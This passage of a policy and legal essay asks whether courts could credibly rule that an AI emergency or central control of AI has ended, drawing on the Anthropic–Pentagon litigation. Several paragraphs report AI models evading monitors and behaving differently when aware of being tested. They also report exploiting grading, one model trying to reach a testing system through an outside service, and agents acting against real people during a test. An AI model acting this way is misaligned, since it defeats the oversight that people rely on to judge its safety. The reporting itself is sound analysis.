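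Advisers have influenced rulings on legal questions. In 2018 three of them took part in a review of the FBI's rules for searching foreign surveillance data for information about Americans. Judge James Boasberg found the rules inadequate, an appeals court agreed, and the FBI changed them. The government published redacted versions of the rulings in 2019, so the public could read much of the reasoning.

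Advisers offer less protection against false or missing facts. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The court had no outside adviser in that case. An adviser might have asked better questions, but would have needed the FBI's underlying files to find most of the mistakes. Many disputes over whether an emergency has ended depend more on facts than on law, so advisers would need the government's underlying files in those cases too.

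### TikTok and the public record

A court can also decline to use secret evidence. In April 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell the video app's US business or face a ban. TikTok, which had about 170 million American users, challenged the law under the First Amendment. The government filed classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see.

In *TikTok v. Garland*, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on January 17, 2025, a week after hearing the case. It said it had relied on the public record, not the classified filings. Gorsuch welcomed this in a separate opinion, because people normally have the right to see the evidence against them and try to show that it is false.

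The justices still gave substantial weight to the government's predictions. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to make ByteDance hand over Americans' data. The Court answered that the government could reasonably infer that China might, even if it had not done so yet. Public evidence of an opportunity and a motive was therefore enough, without secret proof. This reasoning would make it hard for a challenger to show that such a danger had passed, since a foreign government can keep the same capability for decades. Trump took office three days after the ruling and repeatedly postponed enforcing the law, which suggests that the risk was less urgent than the deadline had implied.

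### Getting it right and being believed

A ruling that an emergency is over has to be accurate, and people who fear the danger must also have some reason to accept it. Secret procedures affect these two aims differently:

| Method | Effect on accuracy | Effect on public belief |
|---|---|---|
| Excluding the evidence under the privilege | Poor, because the judge loses evidence that may be decisive | Poor, because the government appears to protect itself |
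| A judge reading alone | Good for checking one document, weak at finding omissions | Depends almost entirely on trust in the judge |
| Cleared lawyers for the challenger | Good, unless judges presume official reports accurate | Better, because the challenger's own side has tested the evidence |
| Special advocates, with disclosure of the main allegations | Good, because the person can answer the main points | Better still, because the public may learn those points too |
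| Outside advisers to the court | Good on law, limited on facts | Modest, and higher if the court publishes its reasons |
| Using only public evidence | Good if the public evidence is representative, risky if it is not | Highest, because anyone can check the reasoning |

The effect on belief also depends on who wins. When judges hear secret evidence and rule for the government, critics can suspect that officials misled the court, as they did in *Korematsu*. That suspicion makes less sense when judges rule against the government after seeing its best evidence. But officials can still warn that the court misunderstood the threat, and the public cannot check whether they are right.

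A court deciding whether an emergency had ended could reduce the conflict by basing its ruling on public evidence and using the secret evidence as a check. A special advocate would search the classified file for anything that contradicted the public account, and the court would announce whether it had found a serious contradiction. This would work well if the public and secret evidence agreed, but if they didn't, the judges would have to explain their ruling without revealing the main reason for it. The same difficulty could arise with AI, where companies as well as governments keep important evidence secret.

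## How have courts treated government claims about AI and national security so far?

No government appears to have declared an emergency over AI itself, so no court has had to decide whether one is over. The closest example is a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Two federal courts reviewed the government's claim that using Claude put national security at risk and reached opposite results within a month.

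### Emergency laws that could reach AI

On December 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI "is a national emergency". Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that the speech did not change the law, because only the president can declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act. Sanders wants Congress to pass a bill that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The bill has been stuck in a Senate committee since September, but Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

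Sanders warned of the loss of many millions of jobs. A court would need quite different evidence to find that an unemployment emergency had ended than to find that an emergency over a possible catastrophe had ended. If a declaration named only "AI", a later court would be unsure which evidence to look for.

A president who declared an emergency would probably turn first to IEEPA, the sanctions law at issue in the tariff cases. President Biden used it in August 2023, when he declared an emergency over China's progress in sensitive technologies, including AI, and restricted American investment in them. But IEEPA is poorly suited to a danger from an American company, because it is aimed at foreign threats and foreign-owned property. It also exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption to block Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Someone who distributes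 a foreign AI model for download could try the same argument.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is easier to apply to American companies. It lets the government demand information from industry and require companies to fill its orders before those of other customers. In October 2023 Biden issued an order that used the Act to make developers of the largest AI models report on their training and safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Act's main powers do not depend on a declared emergency, so a court ruling that an emergency had ended would not necessarily stop the government from using them.

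A provision of the Communications Act allows a president who has proclaimed a war or threat of war to close facilities for wire communication, but only until six months after the war or threat has ended. Whether a data centre is such a facility is untested, and the provision does not specify who decides that a threat of war has ended.

### How the dispute with Anthropic began

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the two signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the department asked to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. It still barred lethal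 autonomous warfare, because it said Claude was not reliable enough, and mass surveillance of Americans, because it said existing law had not anticipated what AI could do.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

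The formal designation followed on March 3, in two letters. Each relied on a different statute, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. One was Section 3252 of Title 10, which protects sensitive military computer systems, and the other was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress requires challenges under the 2018 Act to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue there as well as in a federal trial court in San Francisco.

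Neither statute is an emergency law, but the government defended its actions much as it would defend an emergency declaration. It predicted a danger, claimed expertise in judging it, and said there had been no time for the usual notice.

### The ruling in San Francisco

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin set aside the designation under Section 3252. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation violated the statute.

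The department argued that predicting supply-chain risks was its special expertise and that review must therefore be "most deferential", a phrase from *Baltimore Gas*. Lin agreed that courts owe the government deference on national security, but she wrote that the designation failed even under "maximum deference" because nothing in the record gave a reason to suspect that Anthropic would commit sabotage.

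The record was thin, with all of the government's reasons in a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated three days after Hegseth had announced the outcome. The department's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence chief, but Michael was the official negotiating with Anthropic. He warned in the memo that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

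Anthropic's staff answered in sworn declarations that a model does not change once the military has installed it, and that the company can't access it, alter it or shut it down. They added that the department and its cloud suppliers test each new version before approving it. The government did not contradict any of this. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version, and conceded that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other "black box" model.

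So Lin did not need her own expert or any secret evidence, since the government had filed its entire record publicly. This is only somewhat encouraging for courts, because she had a technical account from just one side. A serious dispute about a dangerous model would probably have qualified people on both sides.

Like Judge Breyer in the Los Angeles case, Lin compared what the government said with what it did. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before calling it a threat. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed the company about a contract, writing that "we are very close here." Later that spring, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos.

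Joel Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case, criticized Lin's decision. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he argues that it gives too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when the supplier of a critical system controls some of its lawful uses. A commander could reasonably worry about that, but Lin left the department free to deal with it by choosing another supplier.

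### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit had been more cautious from the start. In April it refused to suspend the other designation while the case went on. The court was reluctant to take on "judicial management" of how the Department of War obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court's finding that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk.

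The 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Katsas read this to include open and well-meant changes, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He accepted that the company's intentions might be noble. Anthropic argued that it had no remote "kill switch". Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military can't rely on old versions forever.

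Both courts had Michael's memo, but they asked different questions about it:

| | San Francisco, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| What the statute covers | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation by anyone, whatever the motive |
| What Anthropic could do | Nothing to a model already in use | Build unwanted limits into the next one |
| Milder measures | No sign that the department had considered any | Hegseth could prefer "a clean break" to a slow inquiry into each use |
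| Lack of advance notice | Unlawful, because nothing was urgent | Justified by the need for speed, and any error was harmless after a later review |
| Why the government acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the statutes. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower wording of Section 3252. But the last two rows of the table are harder to reconcile, because the same officials issued both designations on the same day after the same dispute.

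Hegseth himself conducted the later review in the table. The department sent Anthropic its supporting material on March 19 and heard the company's objections, and on June 3 he refused to change his decision. If courts applied this reasoning to emergencies, a government could act first and fix a faulty procedure by confirming its decision months later.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the Act lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she concluded that the word means deliberate, deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not intend the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront" enforcement of its terms. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026) makes a similar objection in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*,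 arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's words described a different kind of threat.

Like the judges who defined "invasion" in the Venezuelan cases, Henderson did not have to second-guess the government about the danger.

The majority's reading would make the risk very hard to end. Every AI developer shapes its models through training, so Anthropic will have the power to "manipulate" Claude for as long as it makes new versions. Anthropic could accept the department's terms, which on the majority's account would remove the reason for the designation. But in a filing that Lin quoted, the government said the danger of secret changes existed "regardless of" the department's contractual rights. If that was the concern, no contract would settle it, and Anthropic would face the same problem as TikTok in *TikTok v. Garland*, where the danger was what a company could be made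 to do.

### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Lin's ruling, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who supported the request, as Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports.

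The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. He bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings favourable to the executive, which is a small sample for a forecast. Until the full court acts, the designation under the 2018 Act stands, and it has no end date.

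Neither court treated the dispute as beyond review, which could help anyone who later challenges an AI emergency. Otherwise, the two rulings are limited evidence of how courts would handle such a challenge. They come from a single dispute, and both could change on appeal. The government was a customer that wanted fewer restrictions on a model, whereas in an AI emergency it would be a regulator imposing them. No judge had to decide whether an AI system could cause a catastrophe.

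The speed of the litigation is more informative. The Washington court expedited the case, but its ruling still came more than six months after the designation. Anthropic announced Mythos during that time, so a court asked about the danger from a company's best model could easily have evidence only about the previous model.

### A draft law that starts with a judge

On October 16, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

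The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates called Anthropic's draft bill weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. The draft would not require the outside evaluators who test models to have a licence, and it would override some state laws. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that wording, but it did not address the court test. Sanders's bill takes the opposite approach to that test. Congress would impose a pause itself, and the government would not have to prove that each model is dangerous.

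Under the draft, a judge would decide at the start of a restriction whether the AI system is dangerous enough to justify it. A challenger seeking to end a restriction would raise much the same technical question, but the burden of proof would differ. If the evidence about a new model were evenly balanced, the government would fail to prove its case and the company could release the model. The same evidence would keep an existing emergency control in place if the company had to prove that the danger had passed.

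The word "imminent" would probably cause the most trouble. In the Michigan case, the Energy Department objected that such a requirement makes officials act too late. That objection is stronger for AI, because once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, no court order can recall every copy. But without some such limit, officials could block a model based on a distant forecast, or because they disliked the company. Lin's findings about the Pentagon's motives are a good reason to make the government prove its case to a judge first.

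If a court blocked a model with an ordinary injunction, federal rules would let the developer ask the court to lift the order on the ground that the facts had changed. The developer would have to prove the change, but a later judge could work from the first judgment, where the court would have stated which danger it found and on what evidence.

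## Could a court credibly rule that an AI risk period is over?

Anthropic's draft bill would have a judge examine one model at a time. A court deciding whether to end central control of AI as a whole would have a harder job, because it would have to consider models nobody has built yet.

A court's ruling would be credible only if it was likely to be right and the losing side trusted it. A company or agency can trust a ruling it disagrees with if it accepts that the judges saw the real evidence and could have decided either way. If the court ended the control over companies, the losing side would include the controller and people who expect a catastrophe. If the court refused, the losing side would include the companies and people who fear what the controller might do with its power.

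### Who wants temporary control, and how would it end?

Some proposals would limit AI development everywhere. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft worldwide moratorium that would cap the computing power developers may use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, is a draft that major governments could adopt to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

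Other proposals would concentrate development in one place. Forethought, a research organisation, has explored a joint project by several governments to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes "at least a short-term monopoly" among the project's aims. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* says a monopoly could reduce racing and leave more time to deal with AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, but lists concentration and abuse of power among the possible harms. These ideas are tentative, and Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of the work as part of a line of research that the organisation does not currently plan to continue.

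Writers on central control have paid much less attention to how it would end. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which analyses a project run by the US government, recommends planning from the beginning for the world after AGI and keeping the option to turn back. The advice is sensible, but a judge could not apply it as a test.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons, climate and the ozone layer. Most of them explain how a single country may leave, but none specified what would have to be true for the whole treaty to end. Finke quotes Scher and colleagues, who do propose such conditions. One is an "established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods", meaning that experts agree on how to make superintelligence do what people intend. A court would have to decide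 how many experts make a consensus, and which experts count.

Finke graded seven types of condition for accuracy (whether the condition tracks the real risk) and verifiability (whether everyone can tell that it has been met). None scored high on both. For example, a fixed time limit is easy to verify but tracks the danger poorly, while progress in safety research and other preparation tracks it well but is harder to verify. The grades are one researcher's judgement, but the two criteria correspond closely to the two parts of credibility.

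He recommends an agreement that lasts five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The limits would therefore take effect before anyone had decided what should end them. It is unclear whether such an organisation, a legislature or a panel of scientists would judge the danger better than a court.

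### The sceptical argument

A sceptic about courts can argue as follows:

1. Whether an AI risk period is over depends on technical facts.
2. Experts disagree about those facts.
3. The controller holds most of the evidence.
4. If a court ends the control too early, the harm could be irreversible.
5. Judges will therefore defer to the controller, and the controller will ignore any judge who does not.

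There is some truth in all four premises. How much they support the conclusion depends on what the law asks the judge to decide.

### Technical facts and divided experts

Judges have handled technical facts when a statute specified which facts mattered. In the Michigan coal plant case, the D.C. Circuit could compare the Energy Department's account with the meaning of "emergency", so it did not have to forecast electricity demand. AI risk is harder to judge because so much of the danger lies in the future. A judge can find out how today's models behave, but the controller will say that the next generation may behave differently, and American courts defer most to predictions of that kind.

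The experts disagree. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for actually helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading.

In the same month, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and very capable models to stay widely available. They want a broad set of defences, of which they consider society's resilience the most neglected.

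So the two sides would look for different evidence that the danger had passed. Someone who shares Christiano's worry would want proof that developers can train models to be reliably honest and helpful. Someone who agrees with Kapoor and colleagues would also ask how well hospitals, banks and power grids could withstand an attack or a failure. On this second view, the danger might shrink gradually, with no clear end. A law that referred only to "the danger from AI" would leave the judge to choose between these views.

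Researchers can test some of the disputed questions, such as whether AI can already automate AI research, which could make progress much faster. Kapoor and colleagues report that in their tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected papers that AI agents had produced. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic considerably. Both findings can be right, because AI does much better on well-specified tasks than on open-ended ones. A judge could follow that distinction after a day of testimony, but the results might be out of date by the time of the ruling. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly because results can go out of date.

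Disagreement among experts can even help a challenger, as it did in Michigan, by weakening the government's claim to special knowledge.

### What the evaluators can tell a court

AI companies now hold the best evidence about their most capable models. If control of AI were centralized, the controller would hold that evidence. In either case, a court would need witnesses who had inside access to the evidence but did not work for the companies or the controller.

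In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious people or competitors, so outsiders would see the evidence and publish their conclusions. It also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

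METR's first such report on AI-driven research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out three weeks later. The evaluators say they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. They were allowed to disclose this and to list the kinds of evidence affected. They also report that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a judge who read it all might remain unsure.

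According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in a public report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. In a private version of the same report, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. If a law had imposed controls at a factor of 2, a court case over this disputed number would have depended on documents that the public could not read.

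A court could obtain evidence that the public cannot. A confidentiality agreement does not normally prevent a judge from ordering a witness to testify, and the judge could hear the redacted evidence in private. As with secret evidence in terrorism cases, this would do more to make the ruling accurate than to make the public believe it. But if the controller were the government, it could also classify the evidence.

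OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has narrower arrangements. It announced in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models and safeguards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Apollo has a team of six for four months. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but agreed that OpenAI had not kept that promise.

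A court asked to end an AI risk period would need to know whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo Research wants to answer the same questions, but it says OpenAI narrowed their AI safety pilot in a way that may leave Apollo unable to do so, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). A judge could still learn about these limits, because Apollo insisted on the right to describe publicly the conditions and limits of its work, as its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains.

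All this access is voluntary, so a controller could withdraw it just before a court case unless the law that created the control also required the controller to admit evaluators.

### When a clean test result means less

Even with full access, evaluators may find it harder to show that a model is safe. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before their release. Developers commonly use one AI system to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's summary of the work, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

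This makes a clean result weaker evidence. Suppose a judge starts out thinking there is a one in five chance that a model would try to escape human control, and monitors have caught nothing. If the monitors would catch nine out of ten such models, the chance falls to about 2 percent. If they would catch only half, it falls only to 11 percent. The controller could truthfully tell the court that it had found no sign of danger and still be unable to say that the danger was over.

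Cryptography offers a more encouraging example of outsiders checking a secret. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), they said they had promptly told the US government and would not reveal their methods. The public therefore had to rely on official descriptions, which did not match. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but in a notice issued with two other federal bodies, it found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to the Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *The world is not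 ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets.

Britain's cybersecurity agency then confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, The Record reported. A court could use such confirmation because it came from experts outside both the companies and the US government. However, the British had learned of the weaknesses from an American briefing. The discovery was also unusually easy to check, because a mathematician who is shown a weakness in a code can test it. Nobody can demonstrate in the same way that no weaknesses remain, and a court that ended an AI risk period would be relying on the absence of a danger.

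### What would a mistake cost?

In a simple numerical version of the sceptic's argument about irreversible harm, the danger continues with probability *p*. Ending control too early would cause 99 units of harm, and keeping it too long would cause 1, mainly because people would wait longer for new medicines and other benefits.

The expected loss is 99 × *p* if the judge ends the control and 1 × (1 − *p*) if the judge keeps it. Ending it is better only when 99*p* is less than 1 − *p*, so *p* must be below 1 percent. If the losses were 999 to 1, *p* would have to be below 0.1 percent.

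No court could measure the danger from AI that precisely, and the controller could stay in control without convincing most experts. A judge might think that Christiano is 95 percent likely to be wrong, that there is no danger if he is wrong, and that "a high risk" means 30 percent. The overall chance of danger would still be 1.5 percent (5 percent of 30 percent), so the judge would keep the control in place. The control would probably continue for as long as one serious expert remained alarmed.

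That calculation treats needless control as a minor harm. But an authority with the exclusive right to build the most powerful AI might use it to make itself impossible to remove. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* warns that if a company ran the first AGI project, its chief executive could ignore the board and shareholders and become a de facto dictator. Forethought thinks governments have far more legitimacy than companies, but an official who controlled AGI might ignore a court in the same way.

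Suppose that permanent, unaccountable rule would cost 100 units, about as much as ending control too early. The table adds that possibility to the cost of needless control:

| Chance that needless control becomes permanent | Expected cost of keeping control too long | End control if the chance of continuing danger is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 percent |
| 10 percent | 11 | 10 percent |
| 32 percent | 33 | 25 percent |
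| 98 percent | 99 | 50 percent |

The table includes entrenchment only where the AI danger has passed, but a controller could also entrench itself while the danger was real. If entrenchment is equally likely in both situations, the limit rises from 10 to 11 percent in the second row and from 25 to 33 percent in the third.

The premise about irreversible harm is true, but it applies both to ending control too early and to keeping it too long. Someone who thinks entrenchment is very unlikely should want a court to be extremely cautious about ending control, but someone who thinks it is likely should not. The invented figures can't establish how likely entrenchment is, but they do show that the "stakes are too high for a judge" argument depends on the controller being trustworthy.

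The court may also have options between full control and none. Finke would raise the limit on computing power in steps. Suppose one step carried a tenth of the risk of ending control altogether, or 9.9 units, and removed half the burden of needless control, or 0.5 units. Leaving entrenchment aside, the step would be worth taking if the chance of continuing danger were below about 5 percent, compared with 1 percent for ending control altogether. A judge could therefore approve a larger training run more easily than the end of all control. The government could also restore the limit if the danger reappeared and it noticed in time.

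Deciding how bad each mistake would be is a policy choice, and US courts sometimes refuse cases that would require them to make one. A legislature can make that choice in advance by writing into law when the control must end. Who should bear the burden of proof is an open question, and with evidence this uncertain, the answer could decide the case.

### One law, three drafts

The sceptic concluded that judges will defer or the controller will ignore them. Judges did defer in most of the disputes over whether a danger had passed. But Judge Breyer in California and Judge Pillard in the coal plant case both ruled against the government when a statute gave them a condition to apply, and President Trump ended the emergency tariffs on the day he lost in the Supreme Court. None of those disputes involved a threat on the scale of an AI catastrophe, and it is an open question how a court would enforce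 its ruling against a controller that commanded the most capable AI.

The wording of the law matters more than the sceptic allows, as a hypothetical case illustrates. In 2027 Congress puts every training run above a certain size under one federal agency because AI agents might escape human control. Two years later the agency blocks a company's training run, and the company asks a court to rule that the danger has passed. The latest public models do well on published tests. Two of three outside evaluators think the safeguards are now adequate, but the third disagrees. The agency says that its secret model, which is more capable than the public ones, still evades the agency's monitoring.

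#### "While the President finds a danger"

Under this draft, the company would almost certainly lose. The judge would check that the president had made a finding and might ask whether it was honest. Either the third evaluator's doubts or a speech like Christiano's would be enough to make it look honest. In *Martin v. Mott* and *Ludecke v. Watkins*, the Supreme Court left such judgements to the president even without wording this generous to him.

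If the risk of escape faded, the president could also cite a different danger in the finding, such as unemployment or China's progress. The Philippine government did something similar when it cited the communist rebels to extend martial law. The company might still defeat a particular restriction by showing that the law did not allow it, as the importers did in the tariff cases, but the emergency would continue.

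The public would learn nothing about AI from a ruling for the government under this draft. The president might be right, but the company would have no reason to believe him.

#### "While a listed test is failed"

Now suppose that the law lists a test in which AI agents try to evade a monitor in simulated tasks, and the best models fail the test if more than one attempt in a thousand succeeds. A judge could check that the testers had used a reliable method and then read the result, much as New York's judges did with Kingston's vacancy survey. If one attempt in two thousand succeeded, the company would win even if the president still saw a danger. The main legal dispute would be whether "the best models" included the agency's secret model.

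This is the easiest draft for a court to apply, but its test could become outdated. A test from 2027 might depend on reading a model's written reasoning, and by 2029 models might do their most important reasoning without writing it down. The judge would have to apply the old test anyway, much as the trade court held Section 122 to its 1970s meaning. Scher and colleagues admit that many of the numbers in their draft treaty are guesses that need more study, and they note that the main nuclear treaty leaves inspection details to separate agreements. Congress could similarly let specialists update the test, but if the controller appointed them, it could keep making the test harder through them.

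People could also manipulate the test. A company could train its models to pass it without making them safer. An official or a rival who wanted the controls to stay could arrange a failure, and Finke warns that people might deliberately cause AI incidents to keep limits in force. A judge who saw only one early result could also be too confident. In a safety test Finke describes, people spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

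Models may distort test results. Apollo Research says its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. In one AISI cybersecurity test, which a mistake had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the testing system. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. AISI treats its count of such cheating as a minimum because its monitor may miss some cases.

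A test can also become unavailable. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after AI agents acted against real people during one of them. It resumed most testing around the start of October, after about two months at most. If the law did not provide for such a pause, the last failed test might keep the control in force because no one could run a new test to replace that result.

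#### "For 180 days, renewable on new published findings"

Under the last draft, the control would expire unless the agency published new evidence for it. By the time the company sued, the agency would have renewed the control four times. The judge would have to decide only whether the latest findings supported another 180 days, not whether AI in general was safe.

Earlier cases help the company. In *Chastleton*, Holmes treated a legislature's view of future conditions as a prediction that events could disprove, and in *Newsom v. Trump*, Breyer required each renewal to meet the statute's condition at the time. If the agency had only reprinted its findings from 2027, the company should win. If the agency had relied on the third evaluator and explained why it gave the other two less weight, its decision would probably survive a reasonableness test, but the company would at least learn what it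 had to disprove in the next six months.

The secret model would be harder to deal with, because the law requires published findings and the agency could not rely on results it kept entirely to itself. It could publish a summary and let an evaluator with a security clearance check it against the full results. That would be weaker than open evidence but stronger than the agency's word alone.

However, renewal can become routine, as it did with the Michigan coal plant, and a court may not rule on an order until long after it has expired. The law would need to set a deadline for rulings, like the 30-day one in the Philippines, and evaluators would have to be ready to testify at short notice.

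Automatic expiry is also dangerous because a president who wanted to please AI companies could let the control lapse while the risk was still high, without a court's approval. Anyone who accepts the 99-to-1 weighting of the two errors should worry more about this than about needless renewals. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring the agency to publish its evidence before an expiry as well as before a renewal.

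This draft still gives a court the best chance of a credible ruling, especially if the findings must include results from current tests by outsiders and no single score decides the case. A ruling for the company would mean that the agency had not justified another 180 days. People who feared a catastrophe could accept that more easily than a declaration that AI was safe, because the agency could return with better evidence.
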